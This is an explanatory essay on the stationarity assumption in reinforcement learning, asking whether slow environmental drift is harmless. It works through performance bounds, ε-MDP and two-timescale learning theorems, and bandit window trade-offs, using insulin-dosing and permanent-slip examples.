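# The stationarity assumption in reinforcement learning, and whether slow changes in the environment are harmless

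## What the stationarity assumption says, and what "slow" and "harmless" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most of its methods rely on the stationarity assumption, which is that the rules by which the environment responds to the agent's actions stay the same for as long as the agent learns and acts. This is usually true in a video game. It is often false in other applications, such as robotics, product recommendation and drug dosing, because motors wear, customers' tastes change, and a patient's response to a drug may change over several months.

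People often keep the assumption when the environment changes slowly, believing that slow change does little harm. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) called this a "popular misconception", based on simulations in which a safety test that ignored the drift failed more often when the drift was slow than when it was fast. The paper cited nobody who holds the belief. The belief is also hard to judge because "slow" and "harm" are both vague. A change that is small each day can be large over a year, and a drift that barely affects an agent's average reward may still make a statistical test unreliable.

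### The Markov decision process

The standard model of the agent's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Insulin dosing, one of the two problems that Chandak and colleagues simulated, is an example. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to keep their blood glucose within a safe range, since very high and very low levels can both kill. In the simulator, one episode (a single self-contained run of the task) is a day of 1,440 one-minute steps. Glucose rises when the simulated patient eats. A doctor has already prescribed a dosage, and the agent must improve on it without ever making the treatment worse.

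An MDP for this task has six parts:

- a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, where a state might list the current glucose level, recent meals and the insulin still active in the body;
- a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, here the possible doses;
- a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives the distribution of a number that is high when glucose is in the healthy range and low when it is near danger;
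- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- a distribution over starting states.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat this as a restriction on the state, not on the world. If insulin injected an hour ago is still working, a state that lists only the current glucose reading is not Markov, and adding the earlier injection to the state fixes this.

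A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent chooses actions in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the policy's performance is its expected return:

$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^t\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now.

### The formal assumption

*Reinforcement Learning*, a widely read 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, states the assumption as follows: the probabilities of each transition and each reward do not change over time. Outcomes can still vary, so the same dose at the same glucose level can lead to different readings on two different days.

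Chandak and colleagues model a changing environment as a non-stationary MDP, a sequence $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ with one ordinary MDP per episode. These MDPs share the same states, actions, discount factor and starting distribution, but each has its own transition function $P_i$ and reward function $R_i$. A policy's performance can therefore depend on the episode, and is written $\rho(\pi, i)$. The stationarity assumption is the special case in which $P_i = P$ and $R_i = R$ for every $i$. In that case $\rho(\pi, i)$ is the same for every $i$, so a fixed policy performs as well in episode 1,000 as in episode 1, apart from luck.

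Stationarity has two practical benefits. First, old data never lose their value, so an engineer can predict how a policy will do tomorrow by averaging over everything in the log. Chandak and colleagues describe this as fitting a horizontal line through the policy's past performance. Second, stationarity simplifies the search for a good policy. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022) note in *Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* that, under stationarity, some fixed policy that looks only at the current state does at least as well as any policy that uses the whole history. The designer can therefore ignore more complicated policies.

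An invented example shows what can go wrong when the assumption fails. Suppose that one unit of insulin initially lowers the patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre, and that the policy aims for a reading of 120. At a reading of 220 it prescribes two units, and the reading falls to 120. If the effect of one unit then grows by 0.1 milligrams per decilitre each day, after 300 days one unit lowers glucose by 80. At the same reading of 220, the unchanged policy still prescribes two units, but they now lower the reading to 60, which is dangerously low.

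### Fixed rules and changing data

The stationarity assumption is easy to confuse with the statistical idea of a stationary time series, whose distribution stays the same over time. Glucose readings can climb after breakfast and fall by noon without violating the assumption. Under the usual premise, as *Markov Decision Processes under External Temporal Processes* (2023) describes it, the state may change constantly while the rules governing its transitions stay fixed. Li and colleagues add that the distribution of states and the policy that gathered the data may both shift over time without affecting which action is best in a given state.

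The opposite confusion is also possible. If a careful doctor notices the patient's growing sensitivity to insulin and reduces the doses to match, the glucose readings look steady even though the body's response to a unit of insulin has changed. Someone who looked only at the readings would conclude that nothing had happened.

A non-stationary environment can also be made stationary mathematically by including whatever is changing in the state. If the state includes the patient's insulin sensitivity, and sensitivity evolves by fixed rules, the environment is stationary again. Sutton and Barto give the example of a slot machine whose payoffs keep changing. The machine is non-stationary to a player with no other information. If its display changes colour whenever the payoffs change, the player can learn the best action for each colour, and the task is fixed. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022)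 similarly treats the temperature difference between summer and winter as part of the pattern to learn rather than as drift.

How much it helps to add a changing variable to the state depends on whether the agent can observe that variable and whether its values recur. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, point out that one can always chain a changing sequence of tasks into one huge fixed task with a partly hidden state. Standard methods for such a task require that the agent can always return to every state. In a record of public health over several decades, the redescription is correct but of little use, because nobody can revisit a past year. Whether an environment is stationary therefore depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state, and the dispute over slow change concerns cases where the state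 omits the drifting quantity.

### Drift rate, drift distance and a second clock

The drift rate is how much the environment changes per step or per episode. For transitions one can measure it as

$$\max_{s,a} \left\| P_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s,a) - P_k(\cdot \mid s,a) \right\|_1$$

which adds up, over all possible next states, the change in each one's probability between one episode and the next, and then takes the worst case over states and actions. The drift distance applies the same measure to episodes that lie further apart: the one in which the data were fresh, or in which somebody set the policy, and the current one. The distance can never exceed the highest rate times the number of episodes between the two, but it can come close to that. In the insulin example, measured directly by the effect of one unit, the rate is a modest 0.1 per day and the distance after 300 days is 30, on a starting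 value of 50.

*Labelling Drifts in a Fault Detection System for Wind Turbine Maintenance* (2021) separates the magnitude of a drift (how far apart its start and end are) from its path length (the sum of all the small changes along the way). If a patient's sensitivity rises until summer and returns to its old value by winter, the drift has a long path length but zero magnitude, and last winter's data still fit this winter well. Theorists call the sum of all changes over a run the variation budget.

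These rates are slow or fast only relative to some other timescale, and the insulin example has at least three to compare them with. One is the data window, the stretch of past episodes used to compute an estimate. The effect of a unit of insulin changes by 1 (2 per cent) over a ten-day window but by 60 per cent over a 300-day window, so an average over the longer window does not describe the patient's current response.

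Change can also be slow or fast relative to how quickly the agent learns. Sutton and Barto recommend that an agent in a changing environment update its estimate $Q$ of an action's value by a constant fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error, $Q_{n+1} = Q_n + \alpha\,(R_n - Q_n)$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a reward from 22 updates ago carries about a tenth of the weight of the newest one, so the estimate mostly reflects recent experience. An agent that averages all past rewards gives them equal weight, so it adapts more slowly with every episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a ratio to compare the change with the agent's ability to adjust. The numerator is the shift in the environment that a model forecasts over a short horizon. The denominator is a cautious estimate, from training runs, of how large a shift the agent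 recovered from safely. A ratio above 1 means that the change is too fast for that agent.

The last timescale is the response time of the physical system. Injected insulin acts over hours, and a drift of 0.1 per day amounts to almost nothing in that time. Whether the drift is slow therefore depends on the timescale it is compared with. It is negligible when dosing insulin for a single meal, manageable for a learner that uses only the last few weeks of data, and severe for an analyst who pools a year of records.

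### Gradual or abrupt, from outside or from within

Slow change is usually gradual, but the two words do not mean the same thing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the gap between its start and end points, so an abrupt drift has width zero. It calls a drift gradual when old and new conditions alternate for a while, with the new ones becoming steadily more frequent, and incremental when a single set of conditions evolves continuously. A faulty insulin pump would cause an abrupt change, while slow weight gain would cause an incremental one. People who call slow change harmless mainly have incremental change in mind.

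The line between abrupt and gradual change is less firm than these definitions suggest. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) points out that abrupt drifts can be small, and that there is no sensible way to distinguish a close series of small abrupt drifts from one extended drift. The same problem arises in the non-stationary MDP. Because each episode has a new set of rules, every change is strictly a jump, and "gradual" can only mean that each jump is small compared with something else.

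Changes in the environment also differ in their cause. In their 2023 paper, Chandak and colleagues call change passive when it comes from outside, active when the agent's own past actions cause it, and hybrid when both happen. Their toy example is a robot that does a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which lowers every later reward for both walking and running, but on any given day running still gives the higher reward. An agent that treats the wear as passive change will therefore run every day and speed up its own decline, even if it tracks the change perfectly. The 2020 paper's method covers only passive change, and only where every policy's performance varies smoothly from episode to episode.

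### Five readings of "harmless"

"Slow change is harmless" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

1. Little loss per step. A policy that works well today works almost as well in the next step or episode, so that $|\rho(\pi,k+1) - \rho(\pi,k)|$ is small. This has a mathematical basis. Csáji and Monostori (2008), in *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, proved that the best achievable value depends on the costs and transition probabilities in a Lipschitz-continuous way, which means that a change in the rules shifts it by at most a constant times the size of the change. How large the constant is remains a separate matter.

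2. Little loss in total. Here the measure is dynamic regret, the reward lost over the whole run relative to the best policy at each moment. Small daily losses need not add up to a small sum. If a policy that nobody updates loses $c$ on the first day, $2c$ on the second and so on, then it has lost $45{,}150c$ after 300 days, although its performance never fell by more than $c$ from one day to the next.

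3. The learner keeps up. An agent that continues to learn stays close to the current best policy. This can hold in an environment that drifts forever and ends up nowhere near its starting point. It offers no comfort about a policy whose training has stopped.

4. A safety test stays valid. Before a new dosing policy replaces the doctor's, a statistical test should establish that it is no worse. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy (the one already in use and accepted as safe), $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the policy in use after the test, which is still $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ if the candidate fails, and $k+\delta$ for the future episode that matters. The guarantee that Chandak and colleagues want is
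$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi_{\text{new}}, k+\delta) \ge \rho(\pi_{\text{ref}}, k+\delta)\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$
where $\alpha$ (no longer the learning rate) is the tolerated chance of an unsafe deployment, 5 per cent in their experiments. The claim is about a comparison. A drift that lowers both policies equally leaves their order intact, while a much smaller drift can reverse the order if the two were nearly level and it affects them differently.

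5. A monitor warns in time. A change detector, which watches the data and raises an alarm when their distribution appears to have moved, does so before the damage becomes serious. Slow drift leaves more time for the alarm, but it also gives the detector less to notice on any one day, so it is not obvious which effect wins.

### Who has stated the belief

Chandak and colleagues don't name anyone who believes that slow changes are harmless. A footnote in the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues is the plainest early statement of the claim that the learner keeps up with such changes. They concede that the stationarity assumption may disappoint readers, because changing environments are one of the reasons to build learning systems. They add that many of the algorithms they cover are "effective in slowly-varying non-stationary environments", but acknowledge that there is very little theory to explain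 this.

Sutton and Barto make similar remarks. They write that the tic-tac-toe program in their opening example also plays well against opponents who "slowly change their way of playing" if its step size never shrinks to zero. Of the slot machine without a coloured display, they say that their methods for changing problems will not work very well unless the true values change slowly. Yet they are hardly defenders of the stationarity assumption. They describe effectively non-stationary problems as the most common in reinforcement learning, and they use a constant step size to avoid assuming that old and new rewards deserve equal weight. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, similarly says that if we know things change only slowly, we can force our estimates to change slowly too.

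Control engineers have held a version of the belief that slow changes are harmless for decades. In gain scheduling, an engineer designs a separate controller for each of several operating conditions, and the system switches or interpolates between them as a measured "scheduling variable" changes. *Gain Scheduling*, a 1992 paper by Jeff Shamma and Michael Athans, cites the rule of thumb "schedule on a slow variable" and traces the restriction to fundamental control concepts. The documentation from MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, recommends the technique for external parameters that vary slowly compared with the control bandwidth, which is roughly how fast the control loop can respond. Most designs treat the system as frozen in time. According to *Gain Scheduling*, a set of lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, this also works when the parameter varies slowly but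 can go wrong when it varies fast.

The engineers' rule is better founded than the 1996 footnote, but it covers an easier case. Their controller measures the drifting variable and adjusts to it, like the player who can see the colour of the display. The rule does not justify ignoring a drift that nobody measures, such as a change in a patient's insulin sensitivity when the insulin policy has no access to it.

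Statements about safety are harder to find. Tomashevskiy writes that the classical methods of safe reinforcement learning, which train an agent under explicit limits on cost or risk, typically assume "stationary or slowly varying environments". The phrase groups the two conditions as if a method built for one would work for the other, which is the most casual form of the belief that slow change is harmless. But Tomashevskiy is summarising other people's work, gives no argument for the grouping, and is discussing limits on an agent's behaviour. Neither Tomashevskiy nor any of the earlier authors claims that a test computed on old data keeps its guaranteed error rate under slow drift, which is the version of the belief that the 2020 experiment puts in doubt.

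## The argument that a small change does little harm

On the first day of drift in the insulin example, the patient's glucose ends at 119.8 instead of 120, a difference too small to matter. The case for keeping the stationarity assumption generalises from days like this one. Laid out in full, it has four premises:

1. From one episode to the next, the environment's rules change only slightly.
2. A fixed policy's performance depends continuously on those rules, so it also changes only slightly.
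3. The policy that was best under the old rules is therefore still close to the best under the new ones.
4. The small changes do not build up into a large one before somebody updates the policy.

Csáji and Monostori give the most careful version of this argument. They hold that "slight" changes in the environment have only "slight" effects on the best achievable value, and that a good policy based on a nearly correct model cannot be arbitrarily bad in reality. Their motive is practical, since a model that included every factor affecting how long a factory job takes, such as workers' fatigue and the quality of the materials, would be too large to solve. The engineer leaves such factors out and accepts that the rules of the simplified model will change slightly over time.

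Their theorems support the two premises about continuity. No theorem of this kind can prove that small changes do not build up, because that depends on how long the environment drifts and in which direction.

### How much one small change can cost

Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on how far the performance of any fixed policy can move in $\delta$ episodes:

$$|\rho(\pi,k) - \rho(\pi,k+\delta)| \le L\delta, \qquad L = \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_P + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R$$

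The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\epsilon_P$ is a cap on the drift rate of the transitions, the summed change in next-state probabilities from one episode to the next.
- $\epsilon_R$ is the same kind of cap for rewards, and limits the change in the expected reward of any action in any state.
- $R_{\max}$ is the largest size that a single reward can have, positive or negative.
- $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that count towards the return. It is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

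A change in the rewards lowers the return by at most its own size at each step, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon. A change in the transitions does more harm because it alters where the agent goes, and therefore which rewards it collects for many steps. In the proof, Chandak and colleagues write performance as the average reward over the states that the policy visits, multiplied by the horizon. They then show that the share of time spent in each state can shift by a total of up to $\gamma\epsilon_P/(1-\gamma)$. This brings in the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, a second time, so the bound on the loss grows with the square of the horizon.

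Suppose that $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and only the transitions change, with $\epsilon_P = 0.001$. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, and $L$ is 9.9. With $\gamma = 0.9$, returns lie between −10 and 10, and $L$ is 0.09. If the rewards had changed by 0.001 instead of the transitions, $L$ would have been 0.1 even with $\gamma = 0.99$.

A bound of 9.9 matters little if no real environment comes near it. To show that the bound is tight, Chandak and colleagues construct an environment with two states and one action, where performance falls from 1 to 0.8, the full amount the bound allows. But they set $\gamma = 0$, so only the first reward counts. This makes the transition term zero and $1-\gamma$ equal to 1, so the example does not test whether the loss can grow with the square of the horizon.

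A slightly different example does test it. An agent is in a good state that pays 1 at every step. At first it stays there forever, and its return is 100. Then the environment changes so that at each step the agent has a 0.0005 chance of slipping into a bad state, which pays −1 and has no exit. One probability has fallen by 0.0005 and another has risen by the same amount, so $\epsilon_P$ is 0.001. The new return is

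$$\frac{2}{1-0.99\times 0.9995} - \frac{1}{1-0.99} \approx 90.6$$

This is a fall of about 9.4, close to the bound of 9.9. The agent has a 0.0005 chance of slipping at each of roughly 100 steps, and after a slip it loses 2 points per step for roughly another 100 steps. Multiplying these numbers gives 10.

Apart from the scale of the rewards, this is the example that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, used to find the exact worst case. The simulation lemma is an older result about the error that comes from evaluating a policy in a slightly wrong model, and the theorem of Chandak and colleagues applies the same reasoning to two successive versions of the environment. For rewards between 0 and 1, and a change in the transitions alone, Lobel and Parr prove that the largest possible error is

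$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_P/2)}$$

For rewards between −1 and 1, this doubles to 9.43, so no change of this size can harm any policy more than the slip does. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites their result as evidence that a better proof will not remove the dependence on the horizon.

The worst case depends on the slip being permanent. If the agent instead returns to the good state after one step, the same change in probability costs about a hundredth as much:

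| $\gamma$ | Possible returns | Bound $L$ | Loss if the slip is permanent | Loss if the agent recovers in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −10 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | −100 to 100 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 | −1,000 to 1,000 | 999 | 666 | 1.0 |

The second premise is therefore true, but it guarantees little for an agent that has a long horizon and cannot undo its mistakes. In the bottom row, a 1 in 2,000 chance of slipping lowers the return by a third of its range. For an agent that recovers quickly, the loss stays at about 0.05% of the range for all three horizons.

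Chandak and colleagues conclude that the bound is too weak to use. Unless the rules change so little that the problem is effectively stationary, they write, performance can still "fluctuate wildly" from one episode to the next. The mathematics therefore does not guarantee that one episode's drift does little damage. They instead assume that performance changes smoothly, which they consider reasonable for medical treatments, product recommendations and robots whose parts wear down.

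### Whether the old policy is still a good choice

The bound compares a policy with its own past performance, but the third premise is about whether another policy would now do much better. Lobel and Parr show that the old best policy falls short of the new best by at most twice the worst-case error, because the change can lower the old policy's value by at most that error and raise another policy's value by at most the same amount. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_P = 0.001$, the shortfall is at most 18.9 on a range of 200. A similar corollary by Csáji and Monostori gives a limit of about 1,960 for the same numbers, which is far more than any policy could lose.

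A small change often causes no shortfall. Csáji and Monostori quote a textbook theorem under which a policy that picks the action that looks best is exactly optimal once the errors in the underlying values are small enough. This is because the best action is usually worth more than the next best by some margin. If the best dose is worth 100 and the next best 96, and the change in the environment moves each value by less than 2, the best dose remains the best. This is the most favourable result for the belief that small changes do little harm, since a small enough change then gives no reason to replace the policy. When two actions are nearly equal in value, a tiny change can reverse their order, but choosing the wrong one then loses little value.

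Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, turned this reasoning into a method for acting after a change when there is no time to retrain. Their motivating example is a city that must station its ambulances after unexpected congestion. They assume that the transition probabilities have changed by at most $\eta$ in total since training, and prove that the best achievable value of any action has then changed by at most $\gamma\eta R/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R$ is the largest reward. They call this bound "admittedly loose". Their method scores each action by a weighted average of its old value and a new estimate from Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures in an up-to-date model.

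One step in their analysis is wrong. They prove that the program picks the best action if the weighted error is at most half the best action's lead in the new environment. Since that lead is unknown when the decision is made, they replace it with the lead in the old environment plus an allowance for the change. But this sum is an upper bound on the new lead, and the proof needs a lower bound. If the program relied entirely on the old values, their condition would hold after any change, which would make the old policy always optimal, and their own experiments show that it isn't.

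In those experiments, Pettet and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four simulated tasks, changed the task, and ran the old policy without retraining. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, walking along a cliff, and landing a spacecraft. A selection of the average scores follows, where higher is better:

| Task | Conditions | Old policy | Fresh search alone |
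|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | gravity 9.8, as in training | 2,500 | 846 |
| | gravity 20 | 2,500 | 918 |
| | gravity 50 | 22 | 779 |
| Frozen lake | every move succeeds, as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 83% of moves succeed | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| | 33% of moves succeed | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| Cliff walking | no slipping, as in training | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | mildest slipping | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Spacecraft | no wind, as in training | 256 | −77 |
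| | strongest wind | 113 | −119 |

Several of these results support the belief. Doubling gravity did not hurt the old pole-balancing policy. On the slightly slippery lake the score fell from 1.00 to 0.83, but fresh search did no better, so the score fell because the lake had become harder, not because the policy was out of date. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value Pettet and colleagues used, their bound for that change is about 3,300, although the maximum score is 1. The old spacecraft policy beat fresh search in every wind they tried.

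The other results show that an engineer who sees a small loss after a small change can infer little about the next change. The pole-balancing policy got a perfect score at gravity 20 and almost nothing at gravity 50. In the cliff task, even the mildest slipping cut the old policy's score by two thirds, while fresh search kept most of its score. Pettet and colleagues also applied each change all at once, so their results concern the size of a change, not its speed.

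### Learning in an environment that stays near one process

So far the policy has been fixed. Szita, Takács and Lörincz (2002), in *ε-MDPs*, asked whether an agent can still learn when the rules vary while it is learning. They studied Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, the algorithm moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

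$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

Szita and colleagues call a changing environment an ε-MDP if there is one fixed MDP, the base process, from which the transition probabilities never stray by more than $\varepsilon$ at any time. The measure of distance is the same sum over next states as before. Szita and colleagues prove that the estimates eventually come and stay close to the base process's optimal values $Q^*$:

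$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \max_{s,a} |Q_t(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)| \le \frac{2\gamma M \varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $M$ is the gap between the highest and lowest values in $Q^*$. The proof pairs each real step with an imaginary one in the base process. The two steps lead to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. When the next states differ, the target of the update is wrong by at most $\gamma M$, so its average error is at most $\gamma M\varepsilon$. The remaining factor of $2/(1-\gamma)$ appears because each estimate depends on other estimates that also contain errors.

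Because its limit depends on $M$, this theorem gives a smaller limit than the earlier bound for environments in which the agent can recover. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the limit is $0.198M$. If a slip lasts one step, $M$ is 2 and the estimates end within about 0.4 of the true values, but if it is permanent, $M$ is 200 and the limit is about 40. These are limits on the errors in the estimates, and a policy that acts on wrong estimates can lose more than the error itself.

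*Searching for Plannable Domains Can Speed Up Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper, lists the conditions. The agent must update every combination of state and action infinitely often, and its learning rates must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. In a 40-by-40 maze, Szita and colleagues also tested an agent that planned as if any move with a high enough chance of success were certain. The plans worked well when only nearly certain moves qualified. They worked reasonably well with a threshold near 0.5 but badly near 0.7, because 0.7 was the true success rate of most moves and the agent could not tell which ones qualified. The theorem therefore looks pessimistic for this maze, but the damage did not grow steadily with the size of the simplification.

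Csáji and Monostori extended the theorem to rewards that also vary, and they allowed any finite number of large deviations as long as the environment eventually settles near the base process. Their limit on the error is much weaker, however. For $\gamma = 0.99$, a largest reward of 1 and a transition change of 0.001, it is 3,960, about twenty times the whole range of returns. They proved that the error shrinks to zero along with the change, but the limit is too large to be useful for such a long horizon.

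### A limit on distance is not a limit on rate

The ε-MDP theorem and the analysis by Pettet and colleagues both limit the drift distance, whereas the claim that slow change is harmless is about the drift rate. Pettet and colleagues chose to limit the total change because earlier models limited the rate and so excluded abrupt jumps. Similarly, the environment in an ε-MDP may switch back and forth at every step, provided that it stays close to the base process.

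A slow drift that keeps going in one direction breaks this condition. Suppose that in the earlier example the chance of a permanent slip starts at zero and rises by 0.0005 in every episode, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Nobody changes the policy. Its performance then develops as follows:

| Episodes since the start | Chance of a slip per step | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 90.6 |
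| 5 | 0.0025 | 60.3 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 33.8 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Performance never falls by more than 9.4 from one episode to the next, but after 20 episodes it has fallen by half of the range. The drift distance is then 0.02. A base process halfway between the two ends is still 0.01 away from each, so the limit in the ε-MDP theorem is $1.98M$. This is almost twice the gap between the best and worst values, so an agent could satisfy the limit without learning anything.

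If the drift is a hundred times slower, the first episode loses only about 0.1 and the decline takes 2,000 episodes instead of 20, but performance still ends at 0.5. For a policy that nobody updates, slower drift delays the damage but does not reduce it. The theorem of Chandak and colleagues also allows a small $L$ to produce a large loss after enough episodes, since its limit is $L$ times the number of episodes. Lobel and Parr point out that this limit is too high for large changes, because it keeps adding errors after there is no probability left to misplace. For the drift in the table, it permits a loss of 198 after 20 episodes, while the actual loss is 99.5, which is already ruinous.

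A small seasonal change is much less of a problem because the environment keeps returning to its starting point, so the ε-MDP theorem can apply indefinitely.

A known limit on how fast the environment changes is still useful if the learning method accounts for the change. *Learning and Planning for Time-Varying MDPs Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ornik and Topcu, 2019) uses such a limit to compute the most likely current model of the environment from the agent's earlier observations. If a probability can change by at most 0.001 per episode, an observation from 20 episodes ago still gives its current value to within 0.02, apart from sampling error, while one from 1,000 episodes ago gives almost no information about it. The method relies on the environment changing slowly but does not treat it as fixed.

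### A fast learner and a slow environment

The fourth premise is easiest to defend when the agent never stops learning, because it can then correct for each small change before the next ones accumulate. The mathematical model for this is two-timescale stochastic approximation. Stochastic approximation means improving an estimate through many small, noisy corrections, as Q-learning does. In the two-timescale version, two quantities change together, each depending on the other:

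$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\left[h(x_n,y_n) + \text{noise}\right], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + b_n\left[g(x_n,y_n) + \text{noise}\right]$$

The step sizes $b_n$ become negligible compared with $a_n$, so $x$ is the fast quantity and $y$ the slow one. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) explains the purpose through a program with two nested loops, where the outer loop would normally wait for the inner loop to finish before each of its own steps. With suitable step sizes, both loops can run at once to the same effect. Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning work this way, with a "critic" that quickly estimates how good the current policy is and an "actor" that slowly improves it.

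Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *Convergence rate of linear two-time-scale stochastic approximation*, call the slow quantity "quasi-static" relative to the fast one. The effect is similar to holding $y$ still and running the updates of $x$ forever. This is the most rigorous sense in which a learner may treat a slowly changing world as fixed, and control engineers reason similarly when they design for a system frozen in time. The conditions are demanding, however. Borkar (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales*, sets them out:

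- The functions $h$ and $g$ are Lipschitz-continuous, and the noise averages zero with limited variance.
- Each sequence of step sizes has an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, and $b_n/a_n$ tends to zero. For example, $a_n = n^{-0.6}$ and $b_n = 1/n$ qualify, and $y$'s steps are then a hundredth the size of $x$'s by step 100,000.
- Both quantities stay bounded.
- For every frozen value of $y$, the fast quantity settles at a single stable point $\lambda(y)$, which itself moves in a Lipschitz-continuous way as $y$ changes.
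- With $x$ at $\lambda(y)$, the slow quantity also settles at a single stable point, $y^*$, from any starting value.

Under these conditions, $y$ converges to $y^*$ and $x$ to $\lambda(y^*)$. Borkar adds that one usually has to prove boundedness separately. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this by rescaling the two quantities at intervals to show that neither grows without limit.

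If $x$ is the agent's estimate and $y$ the environment, this argument does concern rate. The learner still arrives at the right answer even if the environment ends up far from where it started, with no small $\varepsilon$ to hold it near a base process. But in the standard applications $y$ is part of the algorithm, so the designer can slow it down. Reducing the learner's step size does not slow the wear on a robot's motors. If the environment drifts at a steady rate while the learner's steps shrink, the learner eventually becomes the slower of the two. The same problem limits the use of the ε-MDP theorem, which requires shrinking steps. A constant step size, which Sutton and Barto recommend for changing problems, keeps the learner fast but leaves it permanently a little behind. Theorists measure the resulting loss as dynamic regret.

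The requirement of a single stable point is also hard to meet. Borkar wrote the 2024 paper because this requirement fails in common cases, such as gradient descent on a function with several local minima, and neural network training is usually such a case. Without the requirement, he can still describe the set of paths that the slow quantity may follow, but he cannot say which of several stable points the fast quantity will reach. A deep reinforcement learning agent could therefore keep up with a slowly changing environment and still follow a poor solution throughout.

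## What it costs a learner to follow a slow change

Whether slow change is harmless to an agent that never stops learning depends on how far the agent lags behind the environment and how much reward it loses as a result.

Most of the theory on this question concerns the multi-armed bandit, which is an MDP with a single state. At each step the learner picks one of $K$ actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees a random reward between 0 and 1 from that arm only. If $\mu_t^k$ is the mean reward of arm $k$ at step $t$, and $a_t$ is the arm that the learner picks, the dynamic regret over $T$ steps is

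$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_k \mu_t^k \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^{a_t}\right]$$

An older yardstick compares the learner with the single arm that would have done best over the whole run. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, point out that this is too lenient when rewards change, because that one arm may itself be a poor choice for much of the run. They limit the environment with a variation budget $V$:

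$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_{t+1}^k - \mu_t^k\right| \le V$$

The drift rate $\delta$ is the most that any arm's mean can change in one step, so the variation over $T$ steps is at most $\delta T$.

### How much of the past to use

Besbes and colleagues describe a tension between "remembering" and "forgetting". An estimate from a few recent observations is noisy, but adding older observations to reduce the noise brings in some that no longer apply.

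In the insulin example, with its drift of 0.1 per day, suppose that estimating the effect of a unit from one day's readings gives a typical error of 10. Averaging over the last $W$ days reduces the typical error from noise to $10/\sqrt{W}$, but the average lags the current effect by about $0.05W$ because its observations are on average $W/2$ days old. A three-day window has a noise error of 5.8 and a lag of 0.15, while a 300-day window has a noise error of 0.6 and a lag of 15. The sum of the two is smallest at about 22 days, where the noise error is 2.1 and the lag is 1.1.

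For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constant factors, the error is

$$\text{error}(W) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{W}} + \delta W$$

The best window makes the two terms about equal, so $W^{3/2} \approx 1/\delta$. The window is then of order $\delta^{-2/3}$ and the error of order $\delta^{1/3}$:

| Drift rate $\delta$ | Best window | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 steps | 0.1 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 steps | 0.01 |
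| 0.000000001 | 1,000,000 steps | 0.001 |

If the environment drifts 1,000 times more slowly, the learner's error falls only tenfold. The learner can average over a window 100 times as long, but this reduces the noise by a factor of only 10.

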